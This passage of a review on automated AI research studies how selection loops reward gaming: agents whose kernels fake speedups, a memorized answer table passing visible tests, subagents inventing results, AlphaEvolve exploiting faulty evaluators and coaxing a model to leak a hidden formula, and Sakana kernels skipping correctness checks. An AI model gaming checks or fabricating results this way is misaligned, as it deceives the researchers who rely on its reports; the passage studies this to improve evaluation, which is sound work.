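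The private scoring script for one task failed on every test case if a single case failed, and AIDE₈₅ contains a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues note that the loop repaired the faulty test instead of exploiting it. The repair seems legitimate, but it could have raised the grade without making the agent better at research. It also means that the agent's code could influence the private scoring, so the two scores were not fully separate. An edit that hid failed test cases might have entered the agent's code in the same way.

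### The test on 38 kernel pairs

A kernel is a small program that runs one operation on a graphics processor. In KernelBench, a benchmark that the loop had not used, an agent must replace a standard operation with a faster kernel that gives the same output. The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. Srikanth and colleagues then put the kernels into programs that train three kinds of neural network, one for text and two for images, to see whether the speedup remained. They tested 38 pairs of kernel and training program.

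A pair counted as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 1.02 times as fast as the original in isolation, but either crashed during training or kept less than half of its speedup there. Both speedups were averages over three attempts.

| Agent | Rate of reward hacking | Pairs out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 55% | 21 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 39% | 15 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 32% | 12 |
| Human-engineered agent | 39% | 15 |

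The paper gives the percentages without confidence intervals, and the counts in the last column are calculated from those percentages. The usual approximation for two independent samples gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 45 percentage points for the drop from AIDE₀ to AIDE₈₅, so the true decline could be large or almost nothing. AIDE₈₅ differs from the human-engineered agent by only three pairs, which could easily be chance.

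Since all the agents worked on the same 38 pairs, a pair-by-pair comparison would be more informative. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if nine pairs stopped counting as reward hacking and none started (*p* = 0.004), but much harder to rule out if 15 stopped and six started (*p* = 0.08). Pairs that share a kernel may also succeed or fail together, so the 38 pairs may carry less information than 38 independent tests.

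The definition depends on results, so an agent that honestly tunes a kernel to the test it can see can still count as reward hacking if the kernel slows down in a real program. An agent that finds no speedup can't count as reward hacking. The rates alone therefore don't show whether the later agents found more real speedups or just fewer false ones.

### Why the rate might have fallen

Srikanth and colleagues say that the rates do not identify which rewrites caused the decline. There are at least four possible explanations.

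Selection on private scores is most relevant to the models of bad science. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of score can matter. It gives coding agents visible tests for individual features of a program and holds back tests that combine those features. In one run, an agent had to write a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run. The agent produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It also produced a 2,900-line table of memorized answers that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program was AIDE, of which AIDE₀ is a pared-down version. It chose the table because it selected on the visible tests.

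The private grade changed decisions in AIDE². About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best version on the public score, so a loop selecting on that score would have kept them. Some of these disagreements must be noise, and a high public score isn't proof of gaming. Still, *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a loop without this separation, which accepted variants by their scores on the same tasks it was optimizing for. One scaffold variant reached a perfect safety score that turned out to be an artifact, even though the variant could not edit any of the files that scored it.

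Greater competence could also explain the decline, because an agent that can find real improvements has less need for false ones. Zhao and colleagues found that stronger language models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden test results, though even the strongest had one. In AIDE² the model stayed the same and only the scaffold improved. The human-engineered agent fits this explanation reasonably well. It gamed less often than AIDE₀ without having gone through the loop, and it did better on two of the four benchmarks and about as well on the other two.

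The outer agent also added an instruction to every prompt in which AIDE₈₅ asks for code. It reminds the model that its solutions will be tested on private data and tells it to prefer robust approaches. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a separate study of kernel and algorithm optimization, suggests that prompts can reduce reward hacking by roughly as much as it fell in this line of agents. Asking agents to criticize their own work reduced gaming on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. Self-criticism had no consistent benefit on ALE-Bench, and in some settings gaming increased.

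If the instruction was responsible, selection may have had little to do with the decline. The outer agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, so it may have written the instruction to address a problem it had noticed. Another addition, a rule meant to stop the agent from submitting a solution with a lucky high score, probably had no effect. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the held-out runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose.

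Finally, the decline could be chance. Even if the rate had no tendency to fall, three values would appear in descending order one time in six. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites, but the researchers report reward-hacking rates for only one line of agents. Such gaps are common. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reviewed 90 studies of systems whose developers call them recursively self-improving. Researchers tested the system on tasks not used for selection in 60% of the studies, but evaluated two or more reruns of the full loop in only 22%.

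The number of attempts is unlikely to explain the fall, because all the agents in the kernel test had the same limit of 20 steps. In the study of self-improving code agents, reward hacking rose with the number of steps, from 26.4% of cases after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

In the most informative comparison, researchers would start many loops from AIDE₀ with the same outer agent and budget. One group of loops would select on the private grade and another of equal size on the public score. A third group could accept rewrites at random, like the neutral runs in the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues. The researchers would then run the kernel test on the final agent from each loop.

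| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Selection on private scores | Gaming falls more with the private grade than with the public score, even among equally capable agents |
| Greater competence | Equally capable agents game equally often, whichever score selected them |
| The added instruction | Gaming rises when researchers delete the instruction from AIDE₈₅, and falls when they add it to AIDE₀ |
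| Chance | Gaming falls in some loops and rises in others, with no consistent difference between the groups |

More than one of these explanations could be true. For example, selection on the private grade might favor the instruction, which might then reduce gaming. Deleting the instruction from the final agents would show how much of the reduction depends on it.

Each loop would take days, and Srikanth and colleagues describe further repeats of their comparison of outer agents as prohibitively expensive. Testing the instruction would be much cheaper because it needs only the 38 kernel pairs and two modified agents. The kernel test could also be run on the final agents from the two further complete runs without evolving any new ones.

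### Two honest papers that the reviewers rejected

The kernel test can detect gaming because a computer can measure speed. Open-ended research has no comparable check, so in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues relied on reviewers who already knew the problems. They gave research agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked people who had written those papers to review the results. One question was whether developers can control a language model's personality traits by editing its parameters. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data.

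Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing time for experiments. The agents did the engineering almost without help, running hundreds of experiments and fixing faults in their computing environment. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the tabular paper 1 out of 6.

Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues polled twelve of their coauthors and counted eleven of the answers. Seven of the eleven expected an agent to cherry-pick its results or p-hack, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result. Four expected an agent to misreport an experiment or lie about it.

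The team then read the logs and all the code the agents had committed, and found no significant reward hacking. The agents had started with more marketable claims but dropped them and reported negative results when the experiments failed. In five cases, a subagent (a helper the main agent had started) invented or misrepresented results. The main agent caught all five before they reached the final draft, but Kirgis and colleagues had specifically instructed it to check its subagents' work.

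The definition of reward hacking here is narrow and covers only a paper that deceives its evaluator into giving a high score to a marketable but unsupported result. Some collaborators thought settling too early on a negative result was a similar fault. The agent working on tabular data tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this "proof by example", though he also called the paper's honesty "commendable". The other reviewer thought the personality results came from "post hoc choices". An agent can therefore disclose everything it did and still draw a conclusion that its evidence doesn't support.

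The team repeated the tabular experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold. That agent also registered its hypotheses and reported a negative result. All the agents worked toward a conference-style review, and those in the two main runs knew the rubric, which may have affected how they behaved. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers.

### From one run to repeated selection

If none of three runs shows gaming, the true rate could still be as high as 63%, by the usual 95% limit. Even at a much lower rate, a development loop could select for gaming. If one scaffold variant in 20 tends to game its score, a loop that tries 100 variants will almost certainly include at least one that does. When gaming raises the score, that variant has a good chance of being selected. A single run can't show this selection effect, because no versions are compared or copied.

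Kirgis and colleagues did not build new agents from the ones that wrote better papers. If they had selected on review scores, the agents' honesty might have counted against them. Each agent withdrew a marketable claim and was left with a negative result, and reviewers gave both papers low scores. A variant that kept its original claim and reported only the favorable experiments might do better with a reviewer who saw only the paper. Expert reviewers might notice the missing evidence, but one of the automated reviewers the agents consulted recommended accepting early drafts of these papers.

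The honest runs still matter because they show where selection would start. A loop that starts with an honest agent has to produce a variant that games before it can select for gaming, whereas AIDE₀ already gamed in more than half of its cases. In Stewart and Plotkin's model, which has two stable states, a field that starts with careful labs tends to stay careful. But an agent that hardly ever games has little room to become more honest, so random edits are more likely to make it less honest. An edit that saves money by removing the instruction to check subagents' work could do this.

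## FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the AI CUDA Engineer: when a program checks the result

A development loop favors gaming only if gaming raises the score. Some results are very hard to find but easy for a computer to check. For these, developers can use an exact verifier, a program that checks directly whether an output has the required property. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use such verifiers to search for mathematical objects. Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer used a similar search to write fast code for graphics processors, but its check was faulty.

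### The search algorithm

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch. The user supplies an evaluator, which scores candidate programs, and a first program, which can be trivial. Usually the user also writes most of the program's code and leaves a single function for the search to improve. FunSearch then repeats four steps:

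1. It picks two programs from a database, favoring those with high scores.
2. It puts them into a prompt in order of score, and a language model writes the next version.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores its output.
4. If the program crashes, takes too long or produces something invalid, FunSearch discards it. Otherwise the program enters the database.

The language model never changes, so all progress is stored in the database. Each new program inherits code and ideas from the two programs in the model's prompt. In the published experiments, the model wrote about a million programs for a typical problem.

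The first step determines how strong selection is. FunSearch groups programs that get the same score on every test input, and picks group *i* with probability

*P*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/*T*),

where *s*ᵢ is the group's score and *T* is a setting called the temperature. A group that scores *T* points higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked. The temperature changes as programs accumulate:

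*T* = *T*₀ × [1 − (*n* mod *N*)/*N*].

Here *n* is the number of programs so far and *N* is the length of a cycle. Selection becomes stricter during each cycle and relaxes when the next one starts. Because FunSearch chooses a group first, a thousand near-copies of one program can't crowd out a program that does well on different inputs. Within a group, it is more likely to choose shorter programs.

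To preserve variety, FunSearch also divides the database into separate populations, called islands, and never mixes programs from different islands in a prompt. Every four hours, it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

If the evaluator were faulty, these resets would spread an exploit. Suppose one of ten islands has a program with an exploit that lifts its score above all the others. That island survives the reset, and on average one of the five emptied islands restarts from it. The number of islands with the exploit then doubles at each reset, on average, so nearly all ten would probably have it within a day.

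### A cap set with 512 points

One problem FunSearch worked on is finding large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line, in a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and lines wrap around at the edges. Mathematicians know the size of the largest cap set only for up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, far too many for anyone to try every subset.

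The program that FunSearch improved starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. FunSearch evolved only the function that assigns the priorities. In eight dimensions, it found a function that produces a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known at the time.

Three different points lie on a line exactly when their values in each coordinate add up to a multiple of 3, so any two points determine the third. To check the result, a computer calculates the third point for each of the 130,816 pairs of the 512 points and confirms that it isn't in the set. The calculation uses only small whole numbers, so there are no rounding errors, and anyone can repeat it without trusting FunSearch. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also simplified the program by hand into an explicit description of the set.

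### AlphaEvolve and the kissing number

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, can evolve whole files of code rather than one short function like FunSearch. It also uses stronger language models, gives them more feedback, and needs thousands of attempts rather than millions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve preserves variety using islands and MAP-Elites, a method that sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind.

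Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. They mostly used it to evolve programs that search for a mathematical object, rather than programs that produce one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, so one call to a language model can lead to a search through millions of candidates.

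The kissing number is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 for circles in a plane and 12 for spheres in three dimensions. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres until AlphaEvolve found one with 593.

The evaluator placed the centers of the outer spheres, each with a radius of 1, at a distance of 2 from the origin. Whenever the distance *d* between two centers was less than 2, it added a penalty of 2 − *d*. An arrangement is valid if the penalties add up to zero, but computers round most decimal numbers, so the total is often only very close to zero. Georgiev and colleagues found that if the total was below about 10⁻²⁰, they could prove that the approximate arrangement could be turned into an exact one.

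One way to construct such a proof is to find points with whole-number coordinates in nearly the same directions as the spheres. If the smallest distance between any two points is at least as large as the greatest distance from any point to the origin, then every two directions are at least 60 degrees apart, so spheres placed in those directions don't overlap. A computer can confirm this condition for all 175,528 pairs without rounding.

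### What an exact verifier guarantees

An object that passes a correct exact check has the required property, however the search found it. The false-positive rate is zero, so the false discovery rate is also zero, even if only one candidate in a million is valid. Selecting the best of many candidates doesn't inflate the result either, because a set of 512 points has that size however lucky the search was. In the earlier calculation with 100 agent variants, by contrast, luck and a score-inflating habit made up most of the winner's score.

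Even a very low error rate in the checker would change this. Suppose a search tries a million candidates, of which one is valid, and the checker wrongly accepts one in 10,000 of the others. It will accept about 100 invalid candidates as well as the valid one, so about 99% of the apparent successes will be false. The search will also build its next candidates on these false successes.

Only four of FunSearch's 140 attempts at the eight-dimensional problem produced the 512-point cap set. If a researcher ran 140 analyses and reported only the four that were significant, readers would have good reason to distrust those results. The 136 failures don't make the cap set any less valid, but they do matter for judging how reliably FunSearch finds such sets.

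Exact checks also let rival developers compare results without access to each other's systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source program that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

The guarantee covers only the property that the verifier checks, not whether the object is the best possible or whether anyone needs it. The best proven upper bound on the kissing number in 11 dimensions is 868, so an arrangement with far more than 593 spheres might exist.

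### Tolerances, finite tests and measurements

Many results from these systems rest on weaker checks than the cap set does.

| Result | How the researchers checked it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical designs, which are sets of points that represent a whole sphere in certain averages | The error was below 10⁻⁸ | Whether an exact design exists nearby |
| A method for tiling square grids | They scored it on grids whose side length is a perfect square | Whether it is optimal for other grids |
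| A rule for packing items into bins | They counted the bins it used on test data | How well it works on other data |
| A Kakeya set, which contains a line in every direction, in three dimensions | A computer checked a formal proof | Whether a smaller set exists |

Georgiev and colleagues call their spherical designs high-precision candidates and leave it to future work to prove that exact designs exist. Without the extra proof, the kissing arrangement would also have been only a high-precision candidate.

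The tiling problem, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on a grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. For a 36 × 36 grid, the minimum is 45 tiles. The prompt called for a method that works on grids of every size, but the evaluator tested only grids whose side length is a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found a method that was optimal for those grids but performed inconsistently on other sizes. The instruction to cover every size didn't affect which programs the loop kept, because the score didn't depend on it.

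Tests on large numbers can still mislead if the numbers aren't large enough. In a problem about how certain sets grow, AlphaEvolve's examples slightly beat the expected growth rate for prime numbers near a billion. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the advantage came from the size of the examples and would become negligible for much larger primes.

A proof can cover infinitely many cases, while tests can cover only some of them. Google's Deep Think system wrote a proof for one construction of three-dimensional Kakeya sets, and another Google system, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. The proofs in four dimensions were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

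Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch to evolve a bin-packing rule on small generated problems, then tested it on standard datasets. On the dataset with the most items, the rule used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.94% for "best fit", a common rule that puts each item into the fullest bin with room for it. This is good evidence that the evolved rule works well in general, because the search never used the test data. But nobody proved that it does, and it could still do badly on items with a different mix of sizes.

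### Scores that were too good to be true

Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited faults in the evaluators. Their clearest example involves graphs, or networks of points connected by edges. A graph with many edges must contain some triangles, and mathematicians already know the minimum share of triangles for every share of edges. To see whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover the curve of these minimums, the researchers had it propose 100 graphs. They plotted each graph's share of triangles against its share of edges, connected the dots with straight lines and scored the result by the area under the lines, with smaller areas scoring better.

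AlphaEvolve soon achieved a smaller area than the true curve allows. The curve bulges upward between some of its points, so a straight line between two real graphs can pass through combinations of edge share and triangle share that no graph has. For example, a graph with half of all possible edges can have as few as 0% of the possible triangles, and one with two-thirds of the edges as few as 22.2%. At an edge share of 0.6, the straight line between them gives 13.3%, but the known formula gives a minimum of 14.2%. AlphaEvolve had placed its graphs where the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

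The researchers fixed the score using two facts that hold for all graphs. As the share of edges grows, the minimum share of triangles never falls, and it rises at most three times as fast. They therefore drew a horizontal line to the left of each dot and a line with a slope of 3 to the right, and measured the area under all of these lines. Under the new score, the two graphs in the example show only that the minimum at 0.6 is at most 22.2%. AlphaEvolve can improve on that only by finding a better graph. With this score, it converged on the correct curve.

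The researchers could tell that the first score was impossible because the problem had a known answer. On an unsolved problem, the same fault might have looked like a discovery. An unexpected score can also expose an error in the theory. In a problem about polynomials, AlphaEvolve could not confirm what the researchers believed, and they found that their analysis had overlooked a condition. They proposed corrected inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

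The first problem the team tried involved integrals, which the evaluator estimated numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with highly irregular functions that exploited the estimate and got impossibly high scores. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment, but they say they would now allow only step functions with steps of fixed width, which had worked well on related problems. The integrals would then reduce to finite sums, so irregularities between the evaluator's sample points couldn't distort the score.

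In a guessing game, evolved programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function and could pay to query a cheap language model that had access to it. The model had instructions not to reveal the function, but it sometimes repeated the formula in its answer. The best programs were then those that got the model to reveal the formula fastest, so the loop refined the exploit after discovering it. Restricting the model to "yes" and "no" seemed to work better, but its answers were often wrong. Such errors matter even more when a language model judges the research itself, as in the AI co-scientist.

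For other problems, the team took precautions in advance. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. Rounding errors could have made nearly parallel cylinders appear to touch, so the evaluator accepted contacts only inside a limited region. Another was to find the largest object that can get through a corridor with two turns. The evaluator moved the object in very small steps and counted only the parts that stayed inside the corridor throughout. This guarantees that AlphaEvolve's object has a volume of at least 1.81, compared with estimates of 1.74 and 1.77 for two earlier candidates.

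More careful checks can be slower, which leaves less time for the search. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes compared a fast evaluator that rounded numbers with a slower one that used exact fractions. They report that preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would guide it toward valid solutions. Both accounts may be right if a first evaluator is quick to write but its faults take much longer to find.

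### The AI CUDA Engineer

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, February 2025) presented Sakana's system for writing kernels for graphics processors. A language model translates an operation from PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, into CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its processors. An evolutionary search then looks for faster versions by combining good kernels and reusing earlier ones from an archive. *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025) quotes Sakana's claim that the kernels ran as much as 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's.

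The evaluator had to check that each kernel gave the right output and then time it. Within days, users of the social network X questioned the results, and one measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had reported a speedup. Lucas Beyer, an OpenAI researcher, pointed to a subtle bug in Sakana's code. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, he added that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with wildly different results, and that this should have made the team stop and think.

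The fault in the evaluation code allowed some kernels to avoid the correctness check. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes one way this can happen. A kernel that does nothing may pass if the evaluator reads its output from memory that still holds the correct answer from an earlier calculation. Such a kernel is faster than any that do the work, so a search that selects for speed will rank it above them all.

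Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a way to cheat and published an account of what went wrong. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said the system could also exploit the benchmark's tasks in other ways. It said it had made the checking and timing code more robust and was revising the paper and its results, and it apologized to readers.

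A better correctness check would not catch every kind of gaming. The Stanford lab also lists cases in which a model calls an existing library instead of writing a kernel, or writes a kernel and never uses it. The output is right in both cases, but the model hasn't done what the benchmark is meant to test. The lab has made its tests stricter and offers a guideline for judging whether a claimed speedup is plausible. Like the known curve in the triangle problem, the guideline can show when a score is too good to be true.

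A kernel's speed also depends on where it runs, and some kernels in the 2026 test by Srikanth and colleagues lost their speedup in real training programs. Longer searches may make gaming more common, as they did in the study of self-improving code agents. With an exact verifier, the extra steps could not have produced false successes.

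## The AI co-scientist and Faraday: when a language model judges the result

No program can check whether a new explanation of liver scarring is correct. Laboratory experiments can test it, but they are slow and expensive, and a research agent can propose many more explanations than anyone could test. So developers often use a language model as the judge. In Google's AI co-scientist, the model's judgments determine which hypotheses the system develops further. Researchers at Inherent used a judge's scores to train the parameters of an agent called Faraday, so selection acted on the model itself.

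### A tournament of hypotheses

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that all ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 models. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language. A generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, and a reflection agent reviews them. A ranking agent then compares them in pairs. It simulates a scientific debate over several turns for the leading hypotheses and makes a quicker comparison for the rest. An evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on the leaders, for example by combining or simplifying them.

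The ranking agent keeps score with Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each hypothesis starts at 1200. If a hypothesis with rating *a* meets one with rating *b*, its expected score is

*E* = 1 / [1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)],

and its new rating is

*a* + *K*(*S* − *E*),

where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets the size of the steps. Suppose *K* is 32, a common value in chess. A correct hypothesis has reached 1300, and a wrong but persuasive one enters at 1200, with an expected score of 0.36. If the judge prefers the wrong one, it gains 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, and the correct one loses as many. A single match has cut the gap from 100 points to 59. If the judge goes on to prefer the wrong hypothesis in 70% of their matches, the ratings will settle with the wrong one about 147 points ahead. The formula uses only the results of matches, so the truth of a hypothesis affects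 its rating only if it affects the judge.

The evolution agent never deletes or changes old hypotheses. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, hypotheses with higher scores get more descendants. Another agent summarizes the criticisms that recur in reviews and debates, and the system adds this summary to the other agents' prompts. That should help them correct real faults, but it also lets new hypotheses adapt to what the reviewers favor. Gottweis and colleagues say the generation agent uses the feedback selectively to avoid overfitting to it.

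### Ratings and correct answers

Across 203 research goals, ratings rose as the system spent more time on a problem. The judge preferred the later hypotheses, but they were not necessarily more likely to be correct. To test whether ratings tracked correctness, Gottweis and colleagues used GPQA diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right for 78.4% of the questions. The tournament ratings therefore track correctness to some extent, at least for questions with known answers.

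In the same test, the judge ranked a revised answer from the evolution agent first on 134 of 150 questions. On those 134, the best original answer was right 95 times (70.9%) and the best revised answer 101 times (75.4%), a gain of 4.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11). Some revised answers may have explained the same choice better, but a higher rating was weak evidence that revision had turned a wrong answer into a right one.

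Single reviews were less informative than the tournament. Gottweis and colleagues measured the probability that a review scores a correct idea above an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for a reviewer who guesses. On GPQA, this probability was between 0.63 and 0.65. In a second test, closer to the system's intended use, the system tried to rediscover the hypotheses of recent biology preprints. The probability was 0.52 in that test, or 0.60 when the reviewer also had the summary of recurring criticisms.

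Human experts compared Co-Scientist with three language models on 11 research goals, ranking the four outputs from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give an average of 2.5. Four language models used as judges also preferred its outputs. Gottweis and colleagues caution that these comparisons are too small for reliable conclusions.

### Laboratory tests

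Gottweis and colleagues also had some of the hypotheses tested on living cells.

| What the system proposed | How many reached the laboratory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for acute myeloid leukemia (AML), a blood cancer | Experts chose 5 from the 30 top-ranked | 3 of 5 reduced cell viability |
| AML drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence for this use | Experts chose the top 3 | 1 of 3 reduced cell viability |
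| Combinations of AML drugs | 7 | 5 of 7 had a combined effect greater than expected in one cell line, and 3 of 7 in another |
| Targets for treating liver scarring | Experts chose 3 top-ranked targets | Drugs for 2 of 3 reduced scarring |

The system and human experts both took part in selecting the single drugs and the liver targets, so the success rates can't be credited to the system alone. The drug tests also included no low-ranked candidates for comparison. Many substances harm cells in a dish, so low-ranked drugs might also have succeeded, and we can't tell how much the ranking helped.

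KIRA6, the one success among the drugs without earlier evidence, also had mixed results. It halved growth at 10 nanomolar in the most sensitive leukemia cells and at 180 nanomolar in noncancerous control cells. But two of the four leukemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug harmed the control cells at lower doses than it harmed those lines.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that Gary Peltz, the Stanford researcher who ran the liver study, had picked two drugs himself and that neither worked. The comparison favors Co-Scientist, but if two of five drugs work, a random choice of three would include both 30% of the time.

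In another test, the microbiologist José Penadés asked Co-Scientist how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria, a question his team had worked on for most of a decade. The system returned five explanations, and the first matched his unpublished finding. A random ranking would have put that explanation first 20% of the time, so the case is stronger evidence that the system can generate good hypotheses than that it can judge them.

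Such outside tests are uncommon. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes Co-Scientist as a rare case and warns that debates, tournaments and reviewer agents "all reduce to one model grading another". Google DeepMind expects the gap between proposing and testing ideas to widen in most disciplines. If it does, model judges would select more ideas without experiments to correct them.

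### Random and consistent errors

Repeating a comparison averages out a judge's random errors, but not its consistent ones. If a judge picks the better of two hypotheses 70% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority verdict of 21 comparisons will be right 97% of the time. But if the judge prefers a wrong hypothesis 70% of the time because of its confident wording, the majority verdict will be wrong 97% of the time. *EvoScientist* (2026) describes a later system that uses an Elo tournament partly because it can produce a stable ranking from noisy judgments. That ranking can still be wrong if the judge's errors are consistent. The tournament also explicitly counts clarity as part of an idea's quality, so better writing can raise an idea's rank.

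Without web search, Co-Scientist's reviewer consistently overrated the novelty of 200 published ideas. Its average rating was 6.14 out of 10, with a 95% interval of 5.93 to 6.34, although none of the ideas was new. More ratings would have narrowed the interval without correcting the error. With web search, the average fell to 2.38. In another test, a simple prompt led the ranking agent to favor whichever hypothesis came second. The debate prompt nearly removed this bias. Developers who know about such a bias can also cancel it by running each comparison in both orders.

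A judge's false-positive rate is the share of unsound results that it approves. In the 2019 model by Smaldino and colleagues, reviewers are equally likely to catch any error, so a lab can't gain by switching to errors that reviewers miss more often. Real judges may be much better at catching some faults than others. Suppose a judge catches 90% of ordinary faults but only 10% of cases where an agent omitted its failed runs. At first, one unsound result in ten has this hidden fault, and the judge approves 18% of all unsound results. Suppose also that developers build the next generation of agents from approved results, and that the new agents inherit each fault.

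| Generation | Share of unsound results with the hidden fault | Share of unsound results the judge approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 90% | 82% |
| 4 | 99% | 89% |

The judge stays the same, but its false-positive rate rises because the agents' faults change. If it missed 18% of all faults at random, the rate would stay at 18%, and requiring three independent approvals would lower it to 0.6%. With the blind spot, three approvals would still let through 72% of unsound results by the fourth generation. The calculation follows only unsound results, so it shows which faults selection favors but can't show how common unsound work becomes.

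*BadScientist* (2025) tests language-model reviewers on papers that another agent fabricated using several manipulation strategies. The reviewers run on three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1), with acceptance thresholds calibrated on data from the 2025 ICLR conference. Since all the papers are unsound, every acceptance is a false positive. GPT-5 separately checks the papers for integrity problems. In a development loop, such a check protects rigor only if it affects the score, because the loop keeps a paper that passes even when the reviewer has written down doubts about it. Papers designed to deceive are a harder test than ordinary agents' mistakes, so acceptance rates from this experiment would not apply directly to other research agents.

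### Training Faraday on a judge's scores

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained Faraday, a model with 27 billion parameters, to replicate published results. For each task, they removed one figure from a paper, and Faraday had an hour and a seventh of a graphics processor to reproduce it by running experiments. If the original experiments needed more computing power than that, Faraday could run a faithful smaller version. Faraday leaves the programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on a much larger model. The 310 tasks came from 100 papers. The 242 tasks from machine-learning papers were used for training, and the 68 from papers on AI in the natural sciences were kept for testing.

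Falck and colleagues considered scoring Faraday on fixed benchmarks, but they argue that agents tend to find solutions that don't generalize beyond the benchmarks, and that people have to build each one by hand. Replication is also hard to score with a formula. An agent could draw the right curve without running the experiment, while a small experiment done honestly might give different numbers from the original. They also suggest that a scoring procedure fixed in advance is easier to game than a judge that examines the whole run afterwards. That seems right for tricks aimed at a particular test, but a judge can also have fixed preferences, and an agent can learn to exploit those during training.

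The judge is Codex running on GPT-5.5, and it uses a separate rubric for each task, written by Claude Opus 4.7. It can inspect the original figure, Faraday's code and its history, the write-up and a record of everything Faraday did. It has ten minutes and the same hardware as Faraday, so it can also rerun the code. It gives a score from 0 to 1 for each of five qualities: resemblance to the original figure, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness of the experiment, effort and scientific integrity. The reward is the average of the five scores.

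Training used a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that compares attempts at the same task. Faraday made eight attempts at each task, and in simplified form the advantage of attempt *i* is

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (average reward of the other seven attempts).

The algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the text of attempts with a positive advantage, and less likely to produce the text of the others. The judge also gives each turn in an attempt a weight, so that important decisions receive more of the credit or blame. If an attempt scores 0.70 and the others average 0.60, its advantage is 0.10, and a turn with a weight of 2 counts as 0.20. When the researchers removed these weights late in training, performance collapsed after about 50 steps.

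Because each reward counts only relative to the others, scoring every attempt 0.1 too high has no effect on training. Errors do harm when they favor some attempts over others. If the judge gave slightly higher scores to confident write-ups, training would make them more common, and Faraday would keep writing that way on new tasks. Such a habit is also harder to remove from a model's parameters than from a scaffold.

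### How well the judge agrees with experts

Falck and colleagues averaged three judgments of each attempt to reduce random error. Three judgments with the task-specific rubrics were about as reliable as eight from a simpler judge that used the same instructions for every task. According to their record of the training stages, they relied on single judgments for roughly the first 490 of 659 steps and began averaging only after that.

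To compare the judge with people, they asked researchers with doctoral training to rank six attempts at each of ten tasks. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. If there are no ties, two rankings put a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs in the same order.

| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
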